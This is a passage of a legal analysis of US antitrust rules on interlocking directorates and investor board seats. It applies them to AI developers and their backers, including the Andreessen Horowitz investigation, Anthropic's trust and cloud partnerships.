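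Private companies cannot sue under Section 5, but xAI had included a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Courts look to Section 5 decisions when they interpret that law. The agencies therefore argued that the judge could consider whether the links between Microsoft and OpenAI were unfair, for example because they helped rivals exchange confidential information. She did not rule on the California claim in either of her 2025 orders, so this argument remains untested.

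Some history supports the FTC's reading of Section 5. In its 1977 *Kraftco* decision, the FTC held that certain interlocks could not escape liability through the "allegedly porous wording of Section 8". It noted that a Senate committee had considered listing interlocking directorates among the practices the FTC Act would prohibit, but had preferred a general ban on unfair competition. This shows that some legislators expected Section 5 to cover interlocks. But Congress passed the Clayton Act only weeks later, and its specific rule on interlocks had its own limits. Those limits would have had little purpose if Section 5 already prohibited every troubling interlock.

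The agencies' other authorities support them less than the quotations suggest. The FTC took a similar view in *Perpetual Federal Savings and Loan*, also in 1977, but the case went to an appeals court and the FTC withdrew its order in 1979. The agencies also quoted *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC*, a 1984 decision in which the Second Circuit said that Section 5 covers conduct that comes close to violating antitrust law or is contrary to its spirit. But the court set aside the FTC's order. It wanted evidence that the companies had acted oppressively, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Microsoft could have pointed to an obvious business reason for its observer, which was to protect its investment.

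Later Commissions have disagreed about how widely to use Section 5. In November 2022 the FTC adopted a broad policy statement that lists interlocks outside the literal terms of the Clayton Act as an example of conduct Section 5 may prohibit. In a 2023 settlement with the FTC, the gas producer EQT gave up a planned link with a rival. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and two other commissioners wrote that an observer on a rival's board could give each company access to the other's secrets and influence over its decisions.

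The 2022 statement was still in force when the agencies cited it in January 2025. It does not bind the courts, and commissioners can withdraw it by a vote, as they did in July 2021 with a narrower statement from 2015. A company planning its board for the next five years cannot safely assume that the FTC's view of Section 5 will stay the same.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, had already objected to this part of the filing. He supported filing the statement of interest but would have left out the argument about Section 5. Ferguson (2025) pointed out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that California courts may learn from decisions on Section 5, but their rulings on California law cannot change the FTC's powers. The FTC therefore had no direct interest in how the judge decided that claim. He added that the argument might not describe the law correctly.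 Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined him.

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman twelve days after he wrote this. He had not objected to the argument about observers and had called the remaining issues in the filing important. Companies that send observers to rival boards therefore had no reason to assume that the change of administration removed the risk.

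## Can a venture firm with partners on two rival boards break the rule?

A venture capital firm that sends different partners to the boards of two rivals breaks Section 8 only if the firm itself counts as a director of both, as the deputization theory holds. Federal trial judges have accepted the theory, but no appeals court has ruled on it. The DOJ is now investigating two board seats held by partners at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest investors in AI.

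### Can a firm "serve as a director"?

The Clayton Act's definition of "person" includes corporations, but investors argue that only a human being can "serve as a director". State law supports this argument, since Delaware and other states require every director to be a natural person.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York answered that objection most fully in *Reading Intern., Inc. v. Oaktree Capital Management LLC* (2003). The owners of the Village East, an independent cinema in Manhattan, complained that two large chains, Loews and Regal, were shutting it out of the most popular films. Oaktree, an investment firm, owned 40 per cent of one chain and 17 per cent of the other, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Oaktree's president, Bruce Karsh, sat on the board of Loews, and another senior Oaktree executive, Stephen Kaplan, sat on the board of Regal.

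Judge Gerard Lynch distinguished between being named as a director and serving as one. He imagined a powerful director of one company, Geppetto, who also wants to run a competitor. Geppetto can't openly take a seat on the competitor's board, so he arranges for a trusted associate, Pinocchio, to get it. Pinocchio agrees to vote as he is told and wears a hidden radio so that Geppetto can listen to the meetings and send him instructions. Pinocchio has the title, but Lynch thought that Geppetto would be serving on both boards in any meaningful sense. A corporation can serve on a board only in this way, through someone else, because it can act only through people.

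The Justice Department had urged this reading in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in October 2003. It pointed out that Congress could easily have written "no natural person" if it had meant to cover only individuals. It added that another part of the Clayton Act forbids any "person" to pay certain commissions, and nobody thinks a company escapes that ban because an employee hands over the money. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a company can properly tell an employee to make a payment, whereas company law expects a director to use her own judgment. A director who simply followed her firm's instructions would be betraying the company whose board she sat on.

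Oaktree's best historical evidence was a footnote in a House committee's report on the 1990 amendment. The footnote stated that Section 8 regulates only direct interlocks. The DOJ replied that it gave no reasons and merely repeated a treatise, whose newer edition favoured applying the ban to firms. Congress also did not change the definition of "person" in 1990, and a footnote is a weak basis for narrowing it.

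Oaktree also argued that Congress was worried about one person knowing both companies' secrets. Lynch answered that directors can pass documents and news to colleagues, and that the idea of information too intangible to share "verges on the silly". He was deciding whether to dismiss the claim before anyone had gathered evidence, so he had to assume that the cinema owners' allegations were true. He did not find that Oaktree had deputized anyone.

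### A bank and a trade union

The DOJ had already used the theory twice, and both cases ended in settlements. The first began with the DOJ's *Complaint* (1970) against the Cleveland Trust Company, a bank. The bank's chairman, George Karch, was a director of Warner & Swasey, the largest American seller of automatic screw machines, which cut and shape metal parts. Allan Shaw, a senior vice-president, was a director of two smaller makers, Pneumo-Dynamics and White Consolidated.

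The DOJ sued only the bank, not Shaw, even though his two seats looked like an ordinary individual interlock. It alleged that Cleveland Trust was a director of all three companies "acting through its agents". Section 8's exclusion for banks did not prevent the suit, because it covers banks whose boards share a director, and here the DOJ alleged that the bank was the director. Cleveland Trust also held about 14 per cent of Pneumo-Dynamics and 11 per cent of Warner & Swasey through its trust department, and the DOJ alleged that the bank used its votes to choose directors and influence management.

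In *United States v. Cleveland Trust Company* (1974), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called this a novel theory and refused to decide it without a full hearing. He thought the answer would depend mainly on how far the bank controlled the two men. An appeals court affirmed his ruling without an opinion. The bank then settled, and the same court's consent decree, *United States v. The Cleveland Trust Co* (1975), barred it from letting its officials serve at the same time on the boards of any two makers of certain machine tools.

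In the second case, members of the machinists' union accepted lower wages in 1993 at two struggling airlines, TWA and Northwest, in return for shares and board seats. The union appointed two directors at TWA and one at Northwest. No person sat on both boards, but the Justice Department's *Complaint* (1994) alleged that the union itself served as a director of both airlines through its three representatives.

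The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1994) let the union keep all three seats but set up what the Justice Department (1994) called a "fire wall" between the representatives. They could not exchange confidential information about fares, routes, costs or schedules, and they could not discuss fares with each other at all on routes where their airlines competed. They could still share information the union needed for wage bargaining. The union could not appoint an active official from a local branch that already had an active official on another airline's board. It also had to name a compliance officer, and its top officers had to certify every year that they understood they could face criminal contempt charges.

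This remedy is hard to reconcile with a per se rule. Under such a rule, a promise to keep secrets should not have helped a union that really was a director of both airlines. The DOJ may have thought that representatives who could not talk to each other were no longer acting as one, or it may have accepted less than the law allowed. Anne Bingaman, who ran its Antitrust Division, praised the settlement for preserving the benefits of employee ownership. Venture firms would prefer the first explanation, but the judgment supports neither, because the union and the DOJ settled without a trial or any admission.

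### Proving that a partner is a deputy

Under Lynch's test, a plaintiff has to prove that the two directors sit on the boards as the firm's deputies, "acting as the puppets or instrumentalities of the corporation's will", rather than in their individual capacities. Showing that both work for the firm is not enough. The cinema owners had alleged that Karsh and Kaplan carefully coordinated Oaktree's strategy for the two chains, and that was enough for their claim to proceed. The plaintiffs in *Pocahontas Supreme Coal Co. v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 1987, did little more than assert that deputization had occurred, and they lost.

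Miles and colleagues argue that venture capital and private equity firms will usually meet the test. They divide control into three powers:

- **Instructing.** A board meets a few times a year, but the partner works for the firm all year round, so the firm has plenty of chances to tell her what it wants.
- **Punishing.** The firm can dismiss her from a very well-paid job.
- **Monitoring.** The firm may not know what she said in a private board meeting. It can see whether the company is moving in the direction the firm wants, and close supervision of the companies they own is a large part of what such investors do.

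Courts also look at whether board service is part of the job or an outside activity that the employer tolerates. The argument that a partner sits on a board as the firm's deputy is strongest here, because investment contracts often give venture firms the right to a board seat, and the firms use those seats to protect and increase the value of their stakes. It would be much harder to describe a partner who joined the board of a local hospital as the firm's deputy.

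The firm may also gain if its companies compete less. Suppose a fund owns 20 per cent of each of two rivals, and the first is considering a price cut that would add $100 million to its own value and take $150 million from the second's. A director who thinks only of the first company should vote for the cut. The fund would gain $20 million on one stake and lose $30 million on the other, so it would prefer no cut. In Miles and colleagues' data, the firm had invested in both companies in 57 per cent of investor-level interlocks.

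They concede that their data cannot show whether firms actually give such instructions. That matters because Lynch asked how the directors were acting, whereas their argument is mostly about what the firm could make the directors do. The general law of agency helps their argument, since it often depends on the right to control someone. But in the Kennecott case, the Second Circuit gave weight to evidence that nobody from the parent companies had ever told the bag maker how to run its business. A judge who took the same approach to a venture firm would want to see emails or minutes in which it told its partners how to vote, which a careful firm will not have written.

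### What the firms can say in reply

Every director owes a duty to the company whose board she sits on. A partner who held one company back to help another in the firm's portfolio would breach that duty, so a court might hesitate to presume that she is doing this. But the duty did not protect Sidney Weinberg, who owed it to both Sears and Goodrich, and a venture partner usually has duties to her firm's funds as well. In a 2013 case about the sale of the software company Trados, Delaware's Court of Chancery treated venture capitalists on the board as conflicted for that reason. The duty therefore doesn't remove the danger, though it does help the firm on the narrower point of whether its partners act as individuals.

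The partners' seniority is another difficulty for the theory. Miles and colleagues note that nearly all the people in these interlocks are partners, founders or other leaders of their firms, and treat this as evidence of close ties. But seniority also makes it less convincing that the firm could punish them. A venture firm can hardly dismiss a founder for ignoring its wishes, as it could a junior employee, and many senior partners run their own investments with little interference. A founder may instead be the one giving the orders, in which case the "person" on both boards would be the founder and not the firm, which is closer to Lynch's story about Geppetto.

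A firm can also separate its partners, as the machinists' union did. It might keep each partner out of discussions of the other's company, withhold that company's board papers, and let both partners vote without consulting anyone. If the firm followed those rules, a plaintiff would struggle to show that either partner was the firm's puppet. The partners' incentives in the price-cut example would not change, however, because partners who share in the firm's profits would still know which outcome pays them more. The firm would also lose much of what it wanted from the seats, since a partner who can't discuss a company with colleagues can't draw on their advice or contacts.

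Finally, the firm can appeal. The Supreme Court left the issue undecided in a footnote to its 1953 W.T. Grant decision. The Fourth Circuit said in 1987 only that the plaintiffs would lose "even if" the theory were sound. Lynch relied heavily on the 1991 Square D decision, but that came from another judge of the same trial court and involved individuals who would themselves have served on both sides. Musk's lawyers pleaded a version of the theory against Reid Hoffman's firm, Greylock, but the judge dismissed it with the rest of the Section 8 claim without discussing it.

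The textual argument for deputization is still better than the argument against it, which would let any investor avoid Section 8 by hiring a second person to sit on the rival's board. It is harder for enforcers to prove deputization than to defend this reading of the statute.

### The investigation of Andreessen Horowitz

Bloomberg reported on 17 August 2026 that the DOJ was investigating Andreessen Horowitz. The investigation concerns two board seats: Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the firm, is a director of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran (Stan, 2026, *The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats*). The firm has invested in both companies, which sell software that businesses use to collect, organise and analyse data. Neither is a frontier AI developer, though press reports call them AI companies.

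Casado was also a director of dbt Labs, another data company, which Fivetran agreed to buy in October 2025. The DOJ reviewed that deal for months and cleared it without conditions, and the purchase closed in June 2026. The DOJ had opened its inquiry into the board seats at about the same time as the merger review, and continued the inquiry after the deal closed. Bloomberg's sources said the DOJ had made no final decision and might take no action.

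The investigation surprised several venture capitalists because Databricks and Fivetran were not competitors when Andreessen Horowitz first backed them, according to *司法部调查a16z董事会利益冲突 AI数据赛道引关注* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Fivetran mainly moves data from the programs where companies create it to where they analyse it. Many of its customers send the data to Databricks, so the two products worked together. Databricks then launched Lakeflow, which does much of the same job as Fivetran.

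That history explains how the overlap arose, but it is a defence only during the one-year grace period. Databricks announced Lakeflow in June 2024, so the year may well be over. The firm could have a better defence based on sales. Databricks had annualised revenue of more than $5 billion in early 2026, and 2 per cent of that is about $100 million. If Databricks earned less than that from Lakeflow and any other products that compete with Fivetran's, the two companies could legally share a director, so it would not matter whether Casado is a deputy.

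If the overlap between Databricks and Fivetran is large enough, the DOJ could argue that Andreessen Horowitz serves on both boards through its partners. It could also argue that Horowitz himself serves on both, by sitting on the Databricks board and controlling Casado's seat at Fivetran. But Casado's record suggests that he may decide for himself how to vote. He leads the group of AI investors whose stakes in the coding tool Cursor and the model marketplace OpenRouter produced a gain worth more than $8 billion, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*.

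The investigation apparently remained open three months later, when Fortune published *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026), an article on investor-level interlocks. Rory Van Loo told the magazine that he and his co-authors first discussed their findings with the DOJ in 2025, and that one of them explained the analysis to officials in more detail in July 2026. Fortune also searched company filings and venture firms' websites, and found partners of Iconiq, Sequoia and Bessemer on the boards of companies that compete or overlap considerably. Andreessen Horowitz could end the matter most easily by having Horowitz or Casado resign from his board, but the courts would then have no chance to rule on the theory.

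### DoorDash and Instacart

Fortune's main example was DoorDash and Instacart, two delivery companies that each have a Sequoia Capital partner on the board. Alfred Lin is a director of DoorDash, and Ravi Gupta is the lead independent director of Instacart. In November 2026 DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for $17 billion. They had discussed a merger in 2021 but gave up because of antitrust concerns. Reuters reported on 16 November that the DOJ would review the new deal, which the companies expect to complete between late 2027 and mid-2028.

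Mark Lemley, one of Van Loo's co-authors, told Garfinkle that directors with duties to both companies are reluctant to let either hurt the other, and may also encourage them to merge, "eliminating competition altogether". His first point fits one person sitting on both boards better than it fits this case, where Lin owes a duty to DoorDash, Gupta owes one to Instacart, and they are connected through Sequoia. His second point applies more directly to investors, because a fund with stakes in two rivals may profit from a merger even if the price is poor for one of them, since it also owns part of the other.

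There is no public evidence that Sequoia arranged this merger or told either partner how to vote, and companies with no directors in common often try to buy their rivals. Gupta also has a good argument that he sits on the board as an individual, because he was Instacart's chief operating officer before he joined Sequoia. Instacart might want him as a director even if he worked elsewhere.

DoorDash and Instacart would be a clearer test of deputization than Databricks and Fivetran. Both deliver groceries to American homes on a large scale, so neither could easily claim that its competitive sales are trivial. But their merger may make the question irrelevant. If the deal closes, there will be only one company. If the DOJ blocks it, the department will have shown that the two are close competitors, and Sequoia will have a strong reason to give up one of the seats.

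### Marc Andreessen's seat at Meta

Marc Andreessen, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, joined Facebook's board in 2008 and was still a director of its parent, Meta, in 2025. His firm has also invested in OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and the French developer Mistral. These stakes create no interlock without a second board seat.

None of OpenAI's directors comes from Andreessen Horowitz, but Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, was a director of Mistral in early 2025. Andreessen Horowitz therefore had partners on the boards of two companies that release rival open-weight models. Midha later founded his own investment firm, which may have ended the link.

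That link was probably lawful even while it lasted. Meta earns its money from advertising, whereas Mistral sells access to its models and no advertising. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it would have lost the 2 per cent exemption only if its sales in competition with Mistral had reached about $4 billion, and they were surely far lower.

Andreessen could also argue that the firm did not deputize him to Meta's board, because he joined it a year before he and Horowitz founded the firm. That argument would defeat the simplest version of the theory, in which the firm fills both seats with its own agents, but not the Geppetto version. Under that version, a plaintiff would have to prove only that Andreessen, who is personally a director of Meta, controlled his partner's vote on the other board.

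The legal risk would be much greater if the firm put a partner on the board of SpaceX, whose social network, X, competes with Meta for advertisers. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue and almost certainly more than 2 per cent of SpaceX's, so once a full year of X's sales counted, the sales exemptions would probably not protect the two seats. A partner on OpenAI's board would be a closer case, because advertising may still be a very small part of OpenAI's sales.

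### Venture capitalists on other AI boards

No venture firm has partners on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital is the only venture capitalist currently on Anthropic's board. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm invests in infrastructure such as airports and power plants. Spark would have to consider the rule if another of its partners joined the board of OpenAI or any other company that sells models competing with Anthropic's.

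Sequoia has owned shares in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, but it has no partner on OpenAI's board. The largest AI developers have raised so much money from so many investors that even a very large investment does not always come with a board seat.

Deputization is more likely to matter at younger companies, where the investor that leads an early funding round commonly asks for a board seat. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, led the $2 billion round that Thinking Machines Lab raised in 2025. A firm that leads rounds at two such companies can end up with a partner on each board. At first, the exemption for small sales will usually protect those seats. They may break the rule if both companies' sales outgrow the exemption while their early backers are still on the boards, which is roughly what happened at Databricks and Fivetran.

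Outsiders may not notice when a venture firm has partners on two rival boards, because private companies, unlike public ones, don't have to name their directors. Miles and colleagues point out that the government often learns of investor-level interlocks only by chance or because someone reports them. A rival lab that suspected one would have to find out who sits on both boards and how the investment firm makes its decisions before it had much of a case.

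## Which ties between AI developers and their backers fall outside Section 8?

Google owns part of Anthropic, rents it computers and sells a rival model. Section 8 does not apply to any of this, because none of it puts the same person on both boards. Many of the closest ties in the AI industry involve no shared director. The ban may also not apply when one of the companies is not a corporation, or when the person who links them is only an adviser or a researcher. Other antitrust laws can apply to some of these ties, but they require a plaintiff to prove more.

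### Does a company have to be a corporation?

Section 8 forbids one person from being a director or officer of "two corporations". Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, a Delaware form that lets directors pursue a public mission and the interests of people the company affects, alongside shareholders' profits (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Such companies still have shares, boards and competitors, so Section 8 applies to them as it does to any other corporation. A nonprofit is usually a corporation too, and Section 8 excludes banks but not charities.

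It is less clear whether Section 8 covers limited liability companies (LLCs) and partnerships. An LLC protects its owners from the business's debts, as a corporation does, but its owners can set by contract how it is run and need not have a board. Nana Wilberforce, Leon Greenfield and Álvaro Mateo Alonso argue in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle that, on a plain reading, one person may help run two competitors if at least one of them is an LLC or a partnership. They cite the Supreme Court's remark in the BankAmerica case that the law "selectively regulates interlocks" among different classes of business organisation. They know of no court that has squarely decided the question.

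Whether Section 8 covers LLCs could matter for Google. Its parent, Alphabet, is a corporation, but Google, which sells Gemini, has been an LLC since 2017. An officer of Google who was not also an officer of Alphabet could argue that she was free to join OpenAI's board, even though Google and OpenAI compete closely.

Makan Delrahim, who ran the DOJ's Antitrust Division in the first Trump administration, argued in 2019 that legal form makes no difference to whether two businesses compete. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2023) added that Section 8's reference to corporations is older than the LLC, so enforcers "must update" how they apply it.

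Khan's argument works better for LLCs than for partnerships. No state allowed LLCs until 1977, and few did when Congress rewrote Section 8 in 1990. But partnerships were common in 1914, and J. P. Morgan's firm, Brandeis's main target, was a partnership. In 1980 Congress extended merger law to partnerships by replacing "corporation" with "person" in Section 7 of the Clayton Act, but it did not make the same change to Section 8 in 1990. The literal reading is therefore better, even though it leaves a loophole.

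If a court accepted that reading, the FTC could still try Section 5 of the FTC Act, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Disconnecting Companies* (2025). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, also covers businesses of every legal form. But it requires an agreement, whereas under Section 8, holding the two positions is enough.

### The Quantum and EQT order

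The FTC took the broader view of legal form in a 2023 natural gas case. EQT, then the largest gas producer in the United States, had agreed to buy two businesses from the private equity firm Quantum for about $5.2 billion. Roughly half the price was cash, and the rest was up to 55 million EQT shares, which would make Quantum one of EQT's largest shareholders. EQT also promised to help put Quantum's chief executive, Wil VanLoh, or another Quantum nominee on EQT's board.

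Quantum competed with EQT through other gas producers in which it had invested. The FTC's explanation of the settlement, *EQT and Quantum; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (Federal Register, 2023), treats VanLoh's two positions as an illegal interlock even though Quantum, unlike EQT, is not a corporation but a limited partnership that sets up its companies as LLCs. It adds that appointing someone else would also have created an illegal interlock, because anyone Quantum appointed would have been its agent.

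The companies settled under an order that keeps Quantum off EQT's board and required it to sell its EQT shares. Until the sale, a trustee had to vote those shares in proportion to the other shareholders' votes. Quantum and EQT also had to dissolve a joint venture that bought mineral rights and gave Quantum access to EQT's drilling plans. Khan concluded that the case "makes clear" that Section 8 applies to limited partnerships and LLCs.

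The FTC's consent order with Quantum and EQT does not establish that Section 8 covers LLCs. The companies accepted certain duties to end the case, so no judge tested the theory behind the complaint. The order binds only those companies. Another LLC can still argue in court that it is not a corporation, and the judge would not have to follow the settlement. But the order does show what the FTC may allege, which matters to a company that would rather give up a board seat than pay for a lawsuit.

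In June 2025, Quantum challenged another part of the theory in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside Decision and Order*, which asked the FTC to cancel the order. It said it had told the FTC in October 2022, less than two months after signing the deal, that it would not take the seat. It argued that nobody violates Section 8 until a person "serves" on both boards, and that its nominee never had. That is a natural reading of "serves", although the Clayton Act also lets the DOJ ask a court to prevent a violation before it happens.

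Quantum had sold the last of its EQT shares in October 2024, years before its deadline, and hoped this would be enough to get the order cancelled. In April 2025 the FTC had cancelled an order against the pipeline company Enbridge after Enbridge sold its stake in a competing pipeline. But in September the FTC voted 3–0 to refuse Quantum's request, because Quantum had not shown that changed facts or the public interest required it to reopen the case. The commissioners were by then all Republicans, so the order, though only a settlement, has survived a change of administration.

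### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

Until October 2025, OpenAI's legal form could have complicated a Section 8 case. Reid Hoffman sat on the board of a nonprofit corporation that controlled a chain of LLCs. Microsoft invested in one of these, OpenAI Global, LLC, and the FTC named another, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as the developer when it studied the partnership. A defendant might have argued that the nonprofit did not compete with Microsoft, and that the LLCs that did compete were not corporations. That argument should fail under the Ninth Circuit's control test, because the nonprofit's board controlled the LLCs and a court could treat their business as the nonprofit's.

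OpenAI then turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, so a director of OpenAI Group can no longer make the argument. Someone who sat only on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, could still make it. The Foundation owned only about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group after the change, but it appoints and can remove all of that company's directors. The Ninth Circuit found that kind of control in the Crocker case, so a director of Alphabet should assume that Section 8 bars her from both of OpenAI's boards.

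Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the wording of Section 8. A special class of shares, called Class T, lets the trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors and remove the directors they elect. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic, and the trust also advises the board and senior managers, according to Anthropic.

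A trustee is neither a director nor an officer, so she could join Alphabet's board without violating the literal terms of Section 8, even though she would help choose the people who oversee Anthropic and might hear about its plans. An enforcer could argue, using a version of the deputization theory, that the trust serves on Anthropic's board through the directors it elects. That argument would be weak on the known facts, because any large shareholder helps elect directors, and someone like Reed Hastings does not work for the trust or have to follow its instructions.

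The trust may also have less power than its right to elect a majority suggests. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's registration statement that the founders will largely run the company through their own special share, Class F, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. On his reading, the trust would take control only once enough founders had left.

Other antitrust laws do not cover a conflicted trustee well. Section 7 of the Clayton Act restricts the purchase of shares, and Alphabet would not acquire any if one of its directors became a trustee. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply if Alphabet and Anthropic used her to reach an agreement, but not merely because she knew both companies' plans. The practical safeguards are her duties as a trustee and the other trustees' judgement in choosing her.

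### Shares without a board seat

Several of the largest technology companies own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, or have agreed to buy them:

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27 per cent in October 2025, before later funding rounds | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 | 14.7 per cent, projected |
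| Google | No known stake | 13.7 per cent, projected |
| Nvidia | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 |

*Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the two companies' projected holdings after Anthropic's IPO. Both were to hold Class N shares, which carry a share of the profits but generally no votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent, presumably on a different measure from the 14.7 per cent projection.

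Section 8 does not apply to any of these stakes, because a shareholder is not a director. But shares in a rival can weaken the incentive to compete with it. Suppose Amazon could win a customer from Anthropic by offering its Nova model at a lower price. The contract would add $10 million to Amazon's profit and take $10 million from Anthropic's. Amazon would lose about $1.5 million through its 14.7 per cent stake in Anthropic, so it would still want the customer, but the contract would be worth about $8.5 million to it instead of $10 million.

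If Amazon had to cut its price so far that the contract would earn it only $1 million, while Anthropic would still lose $10 million, Amazon would lose more on its shares than it gained from the contract. It would do better to leave the customer with Anthropic. The stake therefore matters most where a price cut would help customers a great deal and the seller very little. Microsoft, with 27 per cent of OpenAI, would have a stronger incentive to leave customers with OpenAI.

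Anthropic, by contrast, owns no comparable share of Amazon, so it has no such reason to leave customers to Amazon's Nova models, and Amazon has almost no votes at Anthropic to make it do so. A shared director would be more dangerous in this respect because she could influence both companies.

Miles and colleagues note that owning shares in several rivals, known as common ownership, is not illegal in itself, and that a plaintiff needs evidence that it harmed competition. They add that scholars have not established how large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard would cause that harm, since such firms do not actively manage the companies whose shares they hold.

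Unlike a passive fund manager, Nvidia negotiates with OpenAI and Anthropic over chips and learns a good deal about their plans. But it has an unusual reason to want them to compete hard, because each buys more chips when it fears falling behind. If the two developers agreed to compete less, Nvidia's shares in them would gain value, while its chip business would probably suffer.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act is the law that best fits these stakes. Its test for mergers also applies when a company buys only part of another's stock, even if the buyer gains neither control nor a board seat. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied Section 7 to the chemical company du Pont, which had owned 23 per cent of General Motors for decades and supplied it with paint and fabric. The government was concerned that the stake helped du Pont win orders that other suppliers should have been free to compete for. Section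 7 therefore covers stakes in customers as well as rivals, and Anthropic is both a customer and a rival of Google.

Under Section 7, unlike Section 8, the government would have to define a market and show that the stake was likely to harm competition in it. Section 7 also does not apply to shares that a company buys solely as an investment and does not use, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition. Amazon and Google could point to their lack of voting rights. The government would answer that their interest in Anthropic goes beyond investment because they also sell it billions of dollars of computing.

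The Quantum case suggests that Section 7 is harder to use. According to Quantum, the FTC first investigated a possible violation of that section, but it secured the sale of the shares with a complaint under Section 8 and Section 5 of the FTC Act instead. The FTC accepted the loss of independent voting power only as a temporary measure, with the trustee voting the shares proportionally until the sale.

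### What cloud and chip partners learn

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. A year later its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had reportedly invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the developers had promised to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services.

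The staff found that the contracts also gave the cloud companies rights that a director might envy. To protect trade secrets, the report often doesn't identify which partnership has which term, but the terms include:

- a right to be consulted, and in some cases limited control over the developer or exclusive treatment;
- data on the developer's finances, the performance of its models and how much computing it will need;
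- access to intellectual property behind its most advanced models;
- permission for the partners to place engineers in each other's companies;
- joint plans for chips that suit the developer's models.

The staff warned that cloud companies could use this information to build their own products, including ones that compete with their partners'. They did not allege that anyone had done so or broken the law. Their evidence stops in September 2024, and some of the ties have since grown. For example, under a deal announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

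An Amazon engineer who helps Anthropic run Claude on Amazon's chips may learn more about the next model than a director who reads a summary before a board meeting. Section 8 doesn't cover the engineer because it applies to the positions people hold, regardless of what they know. This makes the ban easy to apply, but it also lets a rival lawfully obtain through a contract much of the information it couldn't lawfully obtain through a shared director.

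Congress could have written a broader law, but a ban on this flow of information would keep suppliers from seeing the customer forecasts they need to plan for very large orders. A supplier that needs years to build a data centre has to know roughly how much computing its customer will want. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes reports that Anthropic's deal with Google covers up to a million chips and that its deal with Amazon is worth nearly $100 billion. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

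A pure supplier such as Broadcom, which helps to make chips for Anthropic and does not sell a rival chatbot, could probably share a director with Anthropic lawfully, because their relationship is vertical. Google also supplies Anthropic but sells a rival chatbot, so it lacks that defence. Even so, the ban does not apply unless the two companies share a director, however much Google learns as a supplier.

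Financing can provide information in the same way. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, help pay for Anthropic's chips. Google can hardly apply its targets without seeing how Anthropic's sales are growing, information any competitor would want.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is the most obvious law to use against such contracts. The contract itself would prove that an agreement exists, but a plaintiff would have a harder time showing that it unreasonably restrains competition. Courts usually weigh the harm in a particular market against benefits such as cheaper computing, and they would consider any rule that kept Anthropic's secrets from the team that builds Gemini. An agreement on the prices of Claude and Gemini would be illegal without that analysis, but nothing in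 the FTC report suggests that one exists.

### Advisers, researchers and founders

Because the ban covers only directors and officers chosen by the board, a chief scientist hired by the chief executive could become a director of a rival. Neither lab would probably want this, for fear of exposing its secrets. Employment contracts and trade secret law also limit what the scientist could reveal, but these restrictions do little to protect customers if both companies are content with the arrangement.

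Companies have some control over who counts as an officer. The ban covers a chief technology officer appointed by the board, but it may not cover her if the company changes its bylaws so that the chief executive appoints her, even though her job stays the same. A judge might ignore the change if the directors still chose her in practice, but an enforcer would need evidence of how they did so.

Advisers are a more likely problem, because people often advise several companies at once. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, left Alphabet's board in June 2019 but remained a technical adviser for a time. Section 8 would not have stopped someone in that position from joining another AI developer's board, even though a former chief executive may hear more about the company and have more influence over it than a new director.

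Founders can keep power over a company after leaving its board, especially if their shares carry extra votes. According to EconoTimes, a company called Founder LLC was to hold 50.1 per cent of the votes at Anthropic after Anthropic's public offering. Suppose a founder left Anthropic's board and her job there, kept her say in how Founder LLC votes, and joined the board of a smaller AI developer. She would help choose Anthropic's directors while owing a duty to its competitor. As worded, Section 8 would not cover her unless a court treated the directors she helped elect as her deputies.

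Section 7 is an awkward alternative, because she would have acquired her shares long before she became involved with the rival. The du Pont case shows that the passage of time is not a complete defence, but the government would still have to prove that her shareholding was likely to lessen competition substantially.

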